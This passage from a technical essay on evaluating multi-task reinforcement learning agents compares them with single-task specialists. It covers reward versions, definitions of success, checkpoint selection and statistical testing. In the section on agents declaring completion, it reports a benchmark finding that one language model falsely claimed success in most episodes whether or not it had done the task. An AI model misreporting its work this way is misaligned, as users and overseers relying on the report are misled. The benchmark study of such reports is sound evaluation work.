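| Soft Modularization | 71.8% | V1 | 71.4% | 84.9% |
| PaCo | 85.4% | V2 | 26.2% | 73.6% |
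| MOORE | 88.7% | V2 | 61.4% | 83.2% |

In the published figures, Soft Modularization is 17 points behind MOORE. When both methods used the same rewards, Soft Modularization was slightly ahead under V2 and 10 points ahead under V1. Much of the apparent progress between the two methods therefore came from the change in rewards. The results on MT50 are less clear. *Meta-World+* gives MOORE's success rate under V2 as 65.3% in one table and 72.0% in another, and Soft Modularization's as 65.8%.

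PaCo's success rate fell from 85.4% in the original work to 73.6% in the rerun. Both results used V2, so the reward version doesn't explain the drop. A more likely cause is a stabilising technique in the original work. When the training loss for one task explodes, PaCo ignores that loss and resets the task-specific parameters. Without this technique, *PaCo* reports 71.6%, close to the rerun's 73.6%.

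The reward version can also affect agents that adapt to new tasks. RL² did much worse with V1, probably because it receives the raw rewards as part of its input. MAML did about equally well with both.

McLean and colleagues advise researchers to state which version of Meta-World they used and to run their own baselines instead of copying published numbers. This is necessary but doesn't guarantee a fair result. *PaCo* reran Soft Modularization on the newer Meta-World and got 63.0%, about 22 points less than McLean and colleagues later got. If a rerun scores well below the published number, the evaluator should look for the reason before using the rerun as the baseline.

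### When return and success disagree

An agent that never completes a task can earn a higher return than one that does. For example, a robot might earn up to 10 per step for getting close to opening a drawer, in an episode of 200 steps. One agent reaches the handle after 20 steps and stays there without opening the drawer, earning 8 per step for a return of about 1,440. A clumsier agent earns 4 per step for 120 steps, then opens the drawer and earns 10 per step for the remaining 80, for a return of 1,280.

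The incentive to linger is even stronger if the episode ends at success, because an agent that finishes gives up all the rewards it could have collected by waiting. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (2022) avoids this by making the rewards before the goal negative, so that every extra step lowers the agent's return.

Agents can also get stuck near the goal because their predicted reward doesn't pinpoint it. *Sparse-TD-JEPA* (2026) describes this in a simulated maze, where an agent's predicted reward was high across most of the room containing the goal. With little to guide it to the exact spot, the agent doubled back and ran out of time. If return were based on distance to the goal, the agent would get considerable credit for a failed episode.

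How far return can mislead depends on how much it rewards partial progress. *Tev* (2026), which trains agents on long workflows, gives 1 for success and adds up to $\lambda$ for the share of the work completed by the end. Let policy 1 succeed with probability $p_1$ and policy 2 with a higher probability $p_2$. In the worst case, policy 1 almost completes the work whenever it fails, while policy 2 completes almost none. Their expected returns are then about $p_1 + \lambda$ and $p_2(1+\lambda)$, so the less successful policy has the higher return if

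$$p_2 - p_1 < \frac{\lambda(1-p_1)}{1+\lambda}$$

*Tev* uses $\lambda = 0.25$. With this value, policy 1 can succeed in 50% of episodes and still have a higher return than a policy that succeeds in up to 60%. If the success rates differ by more than 20 points, the policy that succeeds more often always has the higher return, whatever the value of $p_1$. When rewards accumulate at every step, as in the drawer example, a policy can have the higher return despite any difference in success, unless the designer of the reward sets a limit.

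#### When almost every episode fails

Return is most useful when success is so rare that success rates can't distinguish the agents. An agent that succeeds in 5% of episodes has a 44% chance of failing every episode in a 16-episode test, and would then have the same success rate as an agent that can't do the task at all. A return that measures partial progress could still distinguish them.

Huang and colleagues made this argument when they chose to report returns on Meta-World, where they found that success rates were very often zero. They also objected that earlier papers had reported only the average success rate over all tasks, but reporting each task's success rate would also address that objection. They published each task's return, and CAMRL had the highest on six of the ten MT10 tasks.

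Their returns are hard to interpret on their own, however. CAMRL scored 213 at pushing a puck and a specialist scored 5, but we can't tell from either number whether the puck ever reached its goal. The negative returns suggest that the experiments used Meta-World's older rewards, under which high returns didn't always lead to success. Huang and colleagues also compared hyperparameter settings by average return over all ten tasks, so the settings they chose may have depended largely on pick and place.

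Before using return in place of success, an evaluator can check how well the two agree. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) did this for web-browsing agents. It collected episodes from partly trained agents on held-out tasks, compared each episode's progress score with whether the agent finished the task, and measured how often high-progress episodes still failed. With the paper's own reward, the success rate rose almost steadily from the tenth of episodes with the least progress to the tenth with the most. The same check works for a robot arm if some agent, such as a well-trained specialist, succeeds often enough to provide examples. If the drawer is still shut at the end of most of the highest-return episodes, return is a poor substitute for success on that task.

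## Define success within an episode

A robot can pull a drawer open and then knock it shut before the episode ends. Some definitions of success count this episode and others don't, so two evaluators can score the same recordings and disagree about which agent did better.

### Conditions on a trajectory

Most definitions start from a condition that either holds or fails at each step. In an episode of $H$ steps, let $c_t = 1$ if the condition holds at step $t$ and $c_t = 0$ if it doesn't. When the task is to move an object to a goal, the condition is usually a distance tolerance:

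$$c_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \lVert o_t - g \rVert < \varepsilon \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $o_t$ is the object's position, $g$ is the goal's position, and $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance. A tight tolerance requires precision and suits tasks such as inserting a plug, while a loose one is enough for sweeping toys into a corner.

The evaluator also needs a rule for turning the steps into a result for the whole episode:

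| Definition | Rule | Behaviour it rewards | Suitable when |
|---|---|---|---|
| At any time | $c_t = 1$ for some $t \le H$ | Reaching the goal, even for one step | Nothing can undo the result, as with ringing a doorbell |
| At the end | $c_H = 1$ | Reaching the goal and staying there, or arriving just in time | The result has to last, as with a plate on a shelf |
| Held for $k$ steps | $c_t = \dots = c_{t+k-1} = 1$ for some $t$ | Stability | Someone has to take the object from the robot |
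| Within a time limit | $c_t = 1$ for some $t \le L$, where $L < H$ | Speed | The object is on a moving conveyor belt |
| Declared by the agent | The agent stops at step $T$ with a correct report, and $c_T = 1$ | Recognising when the task is done | Nobody is watching the robot |
| Partial credit | The score is the share of the task completed | Progress, even without finishing | Half-finished work has some value |

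An agent's success rate is never lower when success counts at any step than when it counts only at the last step, because an episode that meets the condition at the last step has met it at some step. Holding the condition for $k$ steps doesn't imply success at the end, nor does success at the end imply holding it for $k$ steps. A robot that keeps a puck on the goal for $k$ steps and then knocks it away passes the hold rule but fails at the end. If the puck first reaches the goal at the last step, the robot fails the hold rule but succeeds at the end. An evaluator who wants to exclude both cases can require the condition to hold for the last $k$ steps.

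Under Meta-World's original rule, an episode counts as successful if the agent succeeds at any time during it. *Benchmarking Massively Parallelized Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Robotics Tasks* introduces a benchmark, *MTBench*, that uses the same rule, and describes it as "less restrictive" than requiring success at the end. Lifting a cup for a moment is a sign of learning in a robot that started from random behaviour, but it is much weaker evidence that the robot could carry the cup across a room.

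Success at any time scores each episode by its best moment. Similarly, some reports score a training run by its best checkpoint alone, and pass@k counts a task as solved if any of $k$ attempts succeeds.

Longer episodes also raise the any-time rate. Suppose an agent moves the puck aimlessly and has a 0.2% chance of hitting the goal at each step, independently of the other steps. The same agent would succeed in 33% of 200-step episodes and 63% of 500-step episodes. The agents being compared therefore need the same episode length.

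### How a definition can favour one side

Suppose a drawer specialist opens the drawer in 95% of episodes, usually within 60 steps, but often bumps it shut afterwards. A multi-task agent opens it in only 80% of episodes and takes about 120 steps, but then leaves it alone. Their success rates in 200-step episodes might be:

| Definition | Specialist | Multi-task agent | Multi-task minus specialist |
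|---|---|---|---|
| At any time | 95% | 80% | −15 points |
| Within 100 steps | 90% | 20% | −70 points |
| At the end | 60% | 78% | +18 points |

The change between the first and last rows depends only on how often each agent loses a success. Let $\ell$ be the share of episodes in which an agent meets the condition at some step but not at the last one. Then

$$\Delta_{\text{end}} = \Delta_{\text{any}} - (\ell_{\text{multi}} - \ell_{\text{single}})$$

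The specialist loses its success in 35% of episodes and the multi-task agent in 2%, so $\Delta_{\text{end}} = -15 - (2 - 35) = 18$.

The specialist's habit may come from when its training episodes ended rather than from training on one task. If they stopped as soon as the drawer opened, the specialist never practised what to do next. An agent that trained in full-length episodes and earned a reward at every step with the drawer open would have learned to leave it open. An evaluator who trains single-task and multi-task agents with different stopping rules can easily mistake the effect of those rules for an effect of sharing one agent across tasks.

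### The same episodes under different rules

In *Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning on Real-Robot Hardware*, Gürtler, Blaes and colleagues (2023) scored the same recorded episodes by several definitions of success. They trained policies by reinforcement learning to control a three-fingered robot, then recorded thousands of episodes in simulation and on real robots. In one task, the robot pushes a cube to within 2 cm of a target. In the other, it lifts the cube to within 2 cm of a target position and turns it to within 22 degrees of a target orientation.

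Some of their datasets are half expert episodes and half episodes from a weaker policy, an earlier checkpoint with random noise added to its actions. They also give the expert half's scores separately, so simple subtraction gives the weaker policy's approximate success rates:

| Task | Expert, any time | Weaker policy, any time | Expert, at the end | Weaker policy, at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
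| Pushing, simulated | 94% | 78% | 94% | 12% |
| Lifting, simulated | 98% | 88% | 88% | 12% |
| Pushing, real | 98% | 46% | 92% | 10% |
| Lifting, real | 86% | 46% | 68% | 12% |

In simulated lifting, the expert leads by 10 points if success counts at any time in the episode, and by 76 if it counts only at the end. The weaker policy usually gets the cube to the target but can't keep it there, no doubt partly because of the added noise. The expert is ahead under both rules in all four rows, so the choice of rule doesn't change the ranking here. But someone who saw only the any-time rates in simulation could conclude that the weaker policy was nearly as good.

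Gürtler and colleagues chose success at the end of an episode as their main definition because a cube can easily pass through the target by accident, while keeping it there takes skill. They also report success at any time because their recordings are training data for other agents, and an episode in which the cube reaches the target and then leaves it can still teach an agent how to get it there.

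They also report the average share of steps at which the cube is on target, which is higher when the cube arrives early and stays there. For the expert that lifts the cube on the real robot, this share is 52%, compared with 67% for success at the end of the episode and 87% for success at any time.

### When the episode stops

Requiring success at the end of an episode has no effect if the evaluator stops the episode at the first success. Every episode that succeeds at any point then also ends in success, so the success rate is the same under either criterion, success at the end or success at any time.

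In *MolmoSpaces*, Kim and colleagues compared stopping at the first success with running every episode to a fixed length. They tested the π family of robot policies, which learned mainly by imitation, and found that the policies sometimes reached a successful state and then undid it, which stopping early would have hidden. Stopping at the first success also gives policies credit for succeeding after repeated attempts. In successful picking episodes, π0 grasped and released objects an average of 4.6 times before succeeding, and the newer π0.5 did so 2.7 times. The medians were 3 and 1, so a few episodes with many attempts raise the averages. A shorter time limit would probably reduce π0's success rate more than π0.5's.

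*MolmoSpaces* also set different time limits, giving the π policies 300 steps and CAP, a competing family of policies, 50. Kim and colleagues explain that CAP normally relies on a vision-language model to tell it when to retry, but their standard tests left that model out. These limits may be reasonable for each system, but part of any difference in success could come from the π policies having time for another attempt.

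An explicit hold condition can have no effect. In *Agent Priors-guided Policy Learning* (2026), a high-level agent chooses which robot policy to run. The evaluation included a hold condition, but all 173 successes with such an agent ended after one satisfied step because the agent then signalled that it was finished. Another 22 successes by a system with fixed rules also ended at the first satisfied step. In one task, which was to put a block in a drawer, a version of the system without a verification step got credit while the block was still falling at about 1.7 metres per second. At 20 control steps per second, the block had moved roughly 8 cm in the last step. Requiring the condition to hold for half a second would have shown whether the block stayed in the drawer.

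Whether success lasts matters most when another skill has to follow. Shukla, Tao and Su (2024), in *ManiSkill-HAB*, trained reinforcement learning policies to pick up and place household objects, and to open and close drawers and fridges. They scored each skill by "success once", which counts success at any step within 200. They then ran the skills in sequence, starting each one as soon as the previous one succeeded. On two of the three long tasks, the robot completed the whole sequence less often than the separate success rates would predict if the skills were independent. Shukla and colleagues suggest that one skill may leave the robot in a poor position for the next, or disturb objects already put in place.

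The same study compares specialists trained on single objects with policies trained on all the objects. In a tidying task with nine kinds of object, the specialists succeeded in 81.8% of picking episodes and the shared policy in 71.6%. For placing, the rates were 65.8% and 63.7%. These are all any-time rates, so the gaps could widen or reverse if the two kinds of policy differ in how well they keep hold of an object. Shukla and colleagues also give a training budget of 50 million steps for picking. If that applied to every policy, each specialist had about nine times as much practice on its object as the shared policy did.

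### Tolerances, side conditions and time

A small change in tolerance can change which kind of agent scores higher. Gürtler and colleagues trained agents on their recordings with several algorithms, including IQL and CRR. On one real-robot lifting dataset, IQL had the higher average return, 827 against 633, but the lower success rate. IQL often brought the cube close to the target without meeting the tolerance, while the cube was further away on average with CRR. A looser tolerance might therefore have given IQL the higher success rate. If the right tolerance isn't obvious from the task, the evaluator can plot the success rate against a range of tolerances.

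Many success conditions also limit what else the robot may do. In *MolmoSpaces*, putting an object into a bowl fails if the robot moves the bowl by more than 10 cm or tilts it by more than 45 degrees. In *ManiSkill-HAB*, an episode fails if the robot collides with things too forcefully. When the robot has to pick up a box of crackers in the tidying task, 35% of the shared policy's episodes and 17% of the specialist's fail because of such collisions. The specialist succeeds in 72% of episodes and the shared policy in 29%. If the episodes that failed because of collisions were counted as successes, the specialist's lead would shrink to 25 points.

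However, that benchmark doesn't prohibit dropping objects. A placing policy can set an object down gently or release it more than 15 cm from the goal, and both count as success if the object ends up in the right place. Dropping is acceptable for a cushion but not for a wine glass. Shukla and colleagues automatically label the events in each episode, including contacts, grasps and drops, so an evaluator can tell gentle placements from drops without watching the videos.

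Time limits are hard to set because it's often unclear whether an unfinished episode needed more time or was never going to succeed. In *Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench* (2026), an AI agent succeeded in 237 of 510 test episodes when it controlled a robot directly, and in 269 or 284 when it could call one of two trained robot policies. Most of the failures reached the step limit. Calling a policy reduced these failures mainly on long tasks and rarely on tasks that required high precision, so a longer limit would probably help with some tasks much more than others.

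Reporting speed separately from success can also mislead. *Offline Preference-Based Trajectory Evaluation* (Diaz, 2026) gives an example with five tasks. System A succeeds on all five in an average of 7.2 steps. System B succeeds on four in an average of 7.75 steps, so A looks both more reliable and faster. But B is faster on each of the four tasks that both complete. A's average is lower only because it includes a fifth task, which A finishes in one step and B never finishes. Comparing times only on episodes that both agents complete avoids this problem, as does comparing the agents episode by episode, putting success first and using time to break ties.

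#### Partial credit

Across several benchmarks for AI agents, Diaz found that yes-or-no scores left two agents tied in about 75% of comparisons on individual test cases. Scoring partial progress reduced ties to about 50%, and methods that also used the timing of that progress reduced them to about 35%.

Like return, however, a partial score is a poor measure of how often the agent finishes. *MTBench* includes 20 kinds of obstacle course for a four-legged robot and scores progress as the share of waypoints the robot reaches. A basic multi-task agent scored 54.5% on the harder courses. That score could mean that it completed just over half of the courses and failed at the start of the rest, or that it got about halfway through every course and completed none. The paper's results table calls these scores success rates, which a reader could easily take to mean the share of courses completed.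 Reporting that share next to the average progress would remove the ambiguity.

### When the agent has to say that it is done

In most benchmarks, the simulator determines when the task is complete. A robot in a home has no such signal, and may continue after finishing or report success after failing. For one of its tasks, finding an object in a house, *MolmoSpaces* requires an explicit declaration of completion and counts a wrong declaration as a failure.

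In *Done, But Not Sure*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) measured how much such a requirement matters. Their benchmark, VIGIL, contains 1,000 episodes in simulated houses, split equally among eight kinds of task. The easiest is to click on a visible object within 5 steps, and the longest allows 40 steps to clear an obstacle and then operate an object behind it. The agent receives a camera image at each step but no confirmation that an action worked. It must end the episode with a report, such as "success", "fail" or, when the task is to check a lamp, "on" or "off".

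They tested 20 models that process images and text. The models followed written instructions and had no training on the benchmark, so the results are evidence about the definition of success and not about the effects of reinforcement learning on many tasks. Each episode receives two scores:

$$W = 1 \text{ if } c_T = 1$$

$$B = 1 \text{ if } c_T = 1 \text{ and the agent ends with a correct report}$$

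$W$ is close to success at the end, with $T$ as the last step. The exception is the task of searching for an object, where the condition remains satisfied once the object has come into view. The averages for six of the models were:

| Model | $W$ | $B$ | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 57.7% | 56.4% | 1.3 points |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 40.4% | 37.1% | 3.3 points |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 39.9% | 17.4% | 22.5 points |
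| Qwen3-VL-32B, standard | 39.2% | 18.9% | 20.3 points |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, thinking | 30.7% | 26.4% | 4.3 points |
| Claude-Sonnet-4 | 25.2% | 21.1% | 4.1 points |

Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B are almost tied on $W$ but nearly 20 points apart on $B$. InternVL satisfied the goal condition in 399 episodes, and in 201 of them it ran out of steps without making a report. After reaching the goal, it mostly kept moving around.

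The standard version of Qwen3-VL-32B leads the "thinking" version by 8.5 points on $W$ but trails it by 7.5 on $B$. The difference is clearest when the task is to click on a visible object. Both versions clicked on the right object in about 70% of episodes, but when success also required a correct report, the standard version's rate fell to 20%, while the thinking version's was 68%.

A small difference between $W$ and $B$ doesn't mean that an agent's reports are reliable. The difference is only 4.1 points for Claude-Sonnet-4, yet it made a false report in 69.9% of episodes. It readily claimed success whether or not it had done the task, so it rarely failed to report a real success. An agent scores zero on $B$ whether it honestly reports failure or falsely claims success, although a false claim is much worse for a user who relies on the report. The rate of false reports therefore needs its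 own column.

Chen and colleagues found little sign that the models were simply running out of time. In ten models they studied closely, correct reports came an average of 0.9 to 1.9 steps after the goal condition first held. Between 65% and 88% of false claims of success came when the agent had made no measurable progress.

In another experiment, the agents were told when an object was out of reach or their path was blocked, but not whether they had reached the goal. Gemini-3.1-Pro's $W$ rose by 13.9 points and its $B$ by 13.0. MiMo-Embodied-7B, a model designed for robotics, gained 3.0 points on $W$ and nothing on $B$. Getting better at the physical part of the task therefore did not always improve the declared success rate.

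Requiring a report also tests whether the agent can use the reporting format. RoboBrain2.5-4B had a $W$ of 94.4% on checking the state of objects but a $B$ of zero, because it always answered "success" or "fail" instead of "on", "off", "open" or "closed". It might still have recognised the states correctly. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that requiring a report may cause failures that wouldn't occur if the agent only had to stop.

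The same problem would arise when comparing a multi-task agent with specialists. If the multi-task agent trained with a "stop" action and the specialists trained in a simulator that ended episodes for them, requiring agents to declare that they had finished would penalise the specialists for lacking a skill they had no chance to learn. Both kinds of agent need the "stop" action during training, with the same reward for using it correctly.

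### Choose before seeing the scores

It is safest to start with a sentence about what the user needs, such as "The drawer should be open wide enough to take out a plate, and stay open." The success criterion might then be that the drawer is at least 60% open for the last 20 steps of a 200-step episode. This is far stricter than the 15% opening that counts as success in *MolmoSpaces*, and most agents would score lower on it.

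The evaluator can test the definition of success on a hand-written controller or on training runs that won't be part of the comparison. If a person watching videos of the episodes disagrees with many of the automatic results, the definition needs to change. After this testing, it should stay fixed, because an evaluator who tries five definitions on the final agents and reports the most favourable one can make an agent look better when the difference is only noise.

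Evaluators can make it possible to apply other definitions of success later, with little extra work, by running every test episode to its full length and recording the object's position, the drawer's opening and any collisions at each step. Anyone can then use the same data to calculate whether the agent succeeded at any step, at the final step, within a time limit or under a different tolerance. Only a definition that requires the agent to declare success needs new episodes, because the agent has to be able to stop.

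One main definition of success is enough if the alternatives give nearly the same difference between the agents. The evaluator should report both success at any time and success at the end of the episode when either agent often succeeds and then undoes it, when the agents were trained with different stopping rules, or when published baselines use Meta-World's any-time rule but the intended use requires a lasting result. If agents must declare that they are done, the evaluator should report success with and without requiring the declaration.

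Different definitions of success don't always produce different rankings. Kim and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 across policies between simulated success rates for picking up objects and real-robot scores that gave partial credit. Agents that differ greatly in skill will often rank the same under any sensible definition. But a multi-task agent and a specialist may be only a few points apart, in which case their order can easily depend on the definition. If the specialist scores higher when success counts at any time in the episode, and the multi-task agent scores higher when it counts only at the end, the useful result is that the specialist opens more drawers but the multi-task agent leaves more of them open.

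## Choose checkpoints, seeds and test episodes

An agent changes throughout training, so its score depends on when the evaluator tests it. The evaluator has to choose which checkpoints (copies of the agent saved during training) to score, how many times to repeat training with a new seed (the number that fixes a run's randomness), and how many test episodes to run.

### The best checkpoint is partly luck

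Suppose an agent has stopped improving and succeeds in exactly 50% of episodes at each of its last ten checkpoints. The evaluator tests each checkpoint in 5 episodes and reports the best result. Let $F(m)$ be the probability that one checkpoint succeeds in at most $m$ of its 5 episodes. If the ten tests are independent, the expected best score is

$$\frac{1}{5}\sum_{m=0}^{4}\left[1 - F(m)^{10}\right] \approx 0.83$$

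The evaluator will report 83% on average for an agent that succeeds half the time.

Testing more often makes this worse. In *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with Context-based Representations*, Sodhani, Zhang and Pineau (2021) tested agents on MT10 at regular intervals, with five episodes per task. They averaged the results over ten seeds and reported the highest average reached during training. When they tested every 1,000 steps instead of every 10,000, the score rose from 84% to 87% for their own method, CARE, and from 73% to 78% for Soft Modularization. They therefore tested every method at the same fixed interval.

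Even with equal intervals, picking the best checkpoint favours specialists for the same reason as picking the best learning rate: each specialist has its own, while the multi-task agent has one for all its tasks. If $s_{i,c}$ is the score on task $i$ at checkpoint $c$, then

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \max_c s_{i,c} \;\ge\; \max_c \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} s_{i,c}$$

Specialists get the left side and the multi-task agent gets the right. Suppose there are ten tasks, and both kinds of agent truly succeed in 50% of episodes on every task at all ten checkpoints. The expected scores are then about:

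| Test episodes per task at each checkpoint | Specialists, each at its own best checkpoint | Multi-task agent at its best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83% | 61% |
| 50 | 61% | 53% |
| 500 | 53% | 51% |

With 5 episodes per task, the specialists appear to lead by 22 points although the agents are equally good.

Part of the asymmetry can be real. A multi-task agent might perform best on drawer tasks halfway through training and on puck tasks at the end. A user who keeps only one network has to compromise between the two, so the comparison should include that compromise. Choosing the multi-task agent's best checkpoint separately for each task gives a score that no single checkpoint can achieve.

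#### How much selection changes published scores

In *BiGym 2.0*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared each training run's best checkpoint with the average of its last five, using nine household tasks for a simulated humanoid robot. They trained each method three times per task and tested about 20 checkpoints from each run, with 100 episodes per checkpoint. The best checkpoint scored between 5.5 and 13.6 points higher on average, depending on the method.

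The choice of checkpoints changed a ranking. On the plate-moving task, the imitation-learning method ACT beat Diffusion Policy 70.0% to 67.3% at the best checkpoint, but trailed it 60.1% to 61.7% over the last five. If 20 checkpoints all had a true success rate of 60% and their errors were independent, picking the best would add about 9 points by luck. ACT's 9.9-point gain is therefore no evidence that its best checkpoint was really better.

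Luck can't explain every gap between the best and final checkpoints. On closing a dishwasher, the reinforcement learning method DEAS scored 97.0% at its best checkpoints but 27.2% at the end, so it must have lost the skill late in training. Without that task, its average gap would be 6.6 points instead of 13.6.

Comparing one method's best score with another's final score is even worse. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) describes such a case among agents that learn Atari games from little practice. An agent called CURL appeared to beat an older one, DER, but CURL's scores came from a protocol that involved taking a maximum. When the researchers scored DER by the same protocol, its scores were far higher than CURL's published results.

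#### Rules that avoid the bias

The simplest rule is to use the final checkpoint. *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as a common default but notes that the final policy may not be the best one the agent reached. Averaging the last five checkpoints, as Zhang and colleagues did for their main results, is less sensitive to one bad checkpoint. Both rules measure what training typically produces, and the evaluator can choose either in advance.

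A user who plans to deploy the agent would rather have a good checkpoint than a typical one, so the evaluator can choose the checkpoint on one set of episodes and score it on another. *Credit Where It Matters* (2026), which trains language-model agents to use a computer's command line, picks each method's checkpoint by its success on validation tasks and keeps the benchmark tasks for the final score. The same rule applies to every method, so a baseline that gets worse late in training can still be scored at an earlier checkpoint.

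The second set of episodes is essential. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of reinforcement learning for language models, describes a search agent checkpoint that scored 66.7% on about 36 trivia questions but 55.6% on 500 questions. With 36 questions, the 95% margin of error around a score of 50% is 16 points either way.

For a test of generalisation, the validation tasks also have to differ from the held-out tasks. If the evaluator picks the checkpoint that does best at pulling a lever, that task has influenced the choice of agent and is no longer properly held out.

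### One training run is not enough

Two runs of the same program can produce very different agents, because the seed affects the network's starting parameters and what the agent tries early on. Sodhani and colleagues reran a standard multi-task baseline, which has a separate output for each task, on MT10 and got an average success rate of 61% over ten seeds. The paper that introduced Meta-World had reported 88% for the same baseline, from one seed.

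The 61% average had a standard error of 3.6 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 11 points across runs. A result of 88% would be 2.4 standard deviations above that average, so a lucky seed probably isn't the whole explanation. The two papers may also have differed in their code or in how they tested the agent, but we can't tell from a single run.

Ten seeds can still leave a lot of uncertainty. CARE scored 84% and Soft Modularization 73%, but the difference was not statistically significant. The specialists scored 90%, which was only about one standard error of the difference above CARE. On MT50 the specialists led by 20 points, about four standard errors, which is much stronger evidence that they were better.

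Many researchers use fewer seeds than this. McLean and colleagues used ten in their 2025 work on network size, but Korniak and colleagues and *BiGym 2.0* used three in 2026. With three runs, a 95% interval extends 4.3 standard errors either side of the mean, more than twice the usual 1.96. Readers who treat one standard error from three runs as a safe margin will often mistake noise for a real difference.

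Estimating how much results vary between training runs requires training the agent more than once. *Credit Where It Matters* evaluates each selected checkpoint three times and reports the standard deviation, but explains that this measures only how much results vary between tests of the same checkpoint.

### Five tasks remain five tasks

A score can vary with the episodes, the seeds and the tasks. Suppose an evaluator trains a multi-task agent with $N$ seeds and tests every run on $K$ held-out tasks, with $E$ episodes per task. If the $K$ tasks are a random sample from a much larger set, the variance of the average score is roughly

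$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{task}}^2}{K} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{episode}}^2}{KNE}$$

Each $\sigma$ is the standard deviation from one source. More episodes reduce only the last term. Take 25 points for tasks, 10 for seeds and 50 for episodes, the last being the value for a success rate of 50%:

| Tasks | Seeds | Episodes per task and seed | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
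| 5 | 5 | 50 | 12.1 points |
| 5 | 5 | 5,000 | 12.0 points |
| 5 | 20 | 50 | 11.4 points |
| 20 | 5 | 50 | 7.2 points |

Running a hundred times as many episodes reduces the error by a tenth of a point, while testing on 20 tasks instead of 5 reduces it by five points. The task term matters only if the evaluator draws conclusions about tasks beyond those tested, so it does not apply to a claim about only the ten tasks of MT10.

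Sodhani and colleagues also ran a zero-shot test in which they trained on eight MT10 tasks and tested on the other two, opening a drawer and opening a window. CARE succeeded in 30% of episodes and PCGrad in 5%. These results are averaged over ten seeds, but they cover only two tasks, both of which involve opening something and closely resemble training tasks.

Test episodes can also be less informative than their number suggests. In *BiGym 2.0*, the dishwasher task always begins in the same state, and the simulator is deterministic. Six control programs written by AI coding agents each scored either 0% or 100% on it, so running 100 episodes gave no more information about these programs than running one.

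### Compare the agents task by task

Tasks usually differ in difficulty far more than agents differ in skill. The evaluator can remove most of that variation by subtracting the specialist's score from the multi-task agent's score on each task and then averaging the differences. In this invented example, the multi-task agent is slightly better on every task:

| Task | Multi-task agent | Specialist | Difference |
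|---|---|---|---|
| Close a door | 95% | 90% | +5 |
| Open a drawer | 80% | 76% | +4 |
| Sweep a puck | 60% | 53% | +7 |
| Pull a lever | 35% | 30% | +5 |
| Place on a shelf | 10% | 6% | +4 |

The average difference is 5 points. If the evaluator treats the two columns as unrelated samples, the standard error of the difference is about 21 points, and the lead looks like noise. Pairing the scores by task reduces the standard error to about 0.5 points and gives a 95% interval of 3.5 to 6.5 points.

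Pairing can also create false confidence. If all the multi-task scores come from one training run, a lucky seed may raise them all together. The differences will then be similar, and the interval will be narrow even though a second run could have reversed them. The specialists' errors are more likely to cancel out because each task has its own training run. With five seeds and ten tasks, the specialists' average comes from 50 independent runs and the multi-task agent's from 5.

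Counting the tasks each agent wins is cruder but needs fewer assumptions. If every task were a coin toss, one agent or the other would win all five tasks 6.25% of the time, so a two-sided test that counts wins can never reach significance at the usual 5% level with only five tasks. With ten tasks, nine wins are enough.

#### Interquartile means and bootstrap intervals

Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean for summarising scores across tasks and runs. With ten tasks and ten runs, the evaluator sorts all 100 normalised scores, discards the lowest 25 and the highest 25, and averages the other 50.

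To get an interval, they use a stratified bootstrap:

1. For each task, draw ten of its ten runs at random, with replacement, so that some runs appear twice and others not at all.
2. Calculate the interquartile mean of the resulting 100 scores.
3. Repeat this thousands of times.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

They tested these tools with 100 runs of each of five algorithms on 26 Atari games. The intervals were reliable with about ten runs per game but too narrow with three. The interquartile mean needed far fewer runs than the median, which was still quite uncertain with 50 runs.

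The bootstrap draws runs separately for each task, which suits single-task agents because each task has its own runs. A multi-task run produces scores on all the tasks together, so the evaluator should draw whole runs instead. Otherwise the confidence interval will be too narrow if runs that do well on one task tend to do well on many others.

The interquartile mean can also hide interference. Suppose the specialists score 80% on all ten tasks, while the multi-task agent scores 80% on eight of them and zero on two. The zeros make up a fifth of the multi-task agent's scores, so they all fall in the lowest quarter, which the interquartile mean discards. The interquartile mean is therefore 80% for both, although the ordinary mean is 80% for the specialists and 64% for the multi-task agent.

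Agarwal and colleagues also suggest reporting the probability of improvement, which is the chance that a randomly chosen run of one method beats a randomly chosen run of the other on a given task, averaged over all tasks. When they applied it to published results on Procgen, a set of 16 games, some claimed improvements had a probability of only 50% to 70%. The measure ignores the size of a win, so it works best alongside the average difference.

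### A careful test of robot policies

A team at the Toyota Research Institute followed much of this advice in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025). Its policies learned by imitation, not reinforcement learning, but the testing methods apply to both. The team pretrained a multi-task model on about 1,700 hours of robot demonstrations. It then compared the pretrained model, copies of that model fine-tuned on one task each, and single-task policies trained from scratch.

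The team ran each policy 50 times per task and condition on real robots and, with a few exceptions, 200 times in simulation. In the real trials, the operator didn't know which policy was controlling the robot. For each starting scene, the operator tested all the policies in random order, using an image overlay to put the objects back in the same places. Other staff rechecked about 27% of the real trials and disagreed with the recorded success in 2.3% of those. The team also used a stricter significance threshold when comparing several policies on the same task, because more comparisons give more chances of a false positive.

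On tasks from the pretraining data, the fine-tuned policies beat the single-task policies on average, both in simulation and on real robots. The lead was clearest in simulations with changed lighting, textures or camera positions, where the fine-tuned policies were significantly better on 10 of 16 tasks, compared with 3 of 16 under normal conditions. They also did better on average on tasks outside the pretraining data, after fine-tuning on them. In simulation, they matched the single-task policies with less than 30% of the task-specific data.

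However, those policies are specialists with multi-task pretraining. The pretrained model without fine-tuning corresponds to the multi-task agent in the usual comparison. Its average performance in simulation was statistically indistinguishable from that of the single-task policies, but it did worse than they did on real robots under normal conditions.

On a single task, even this study could miss sizeable differences. With success rates near 50%, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 20 percentage points with 50 trials each and about 10 with 200. The team argues that many robotics papers may be measuring noise because they use too few trials.

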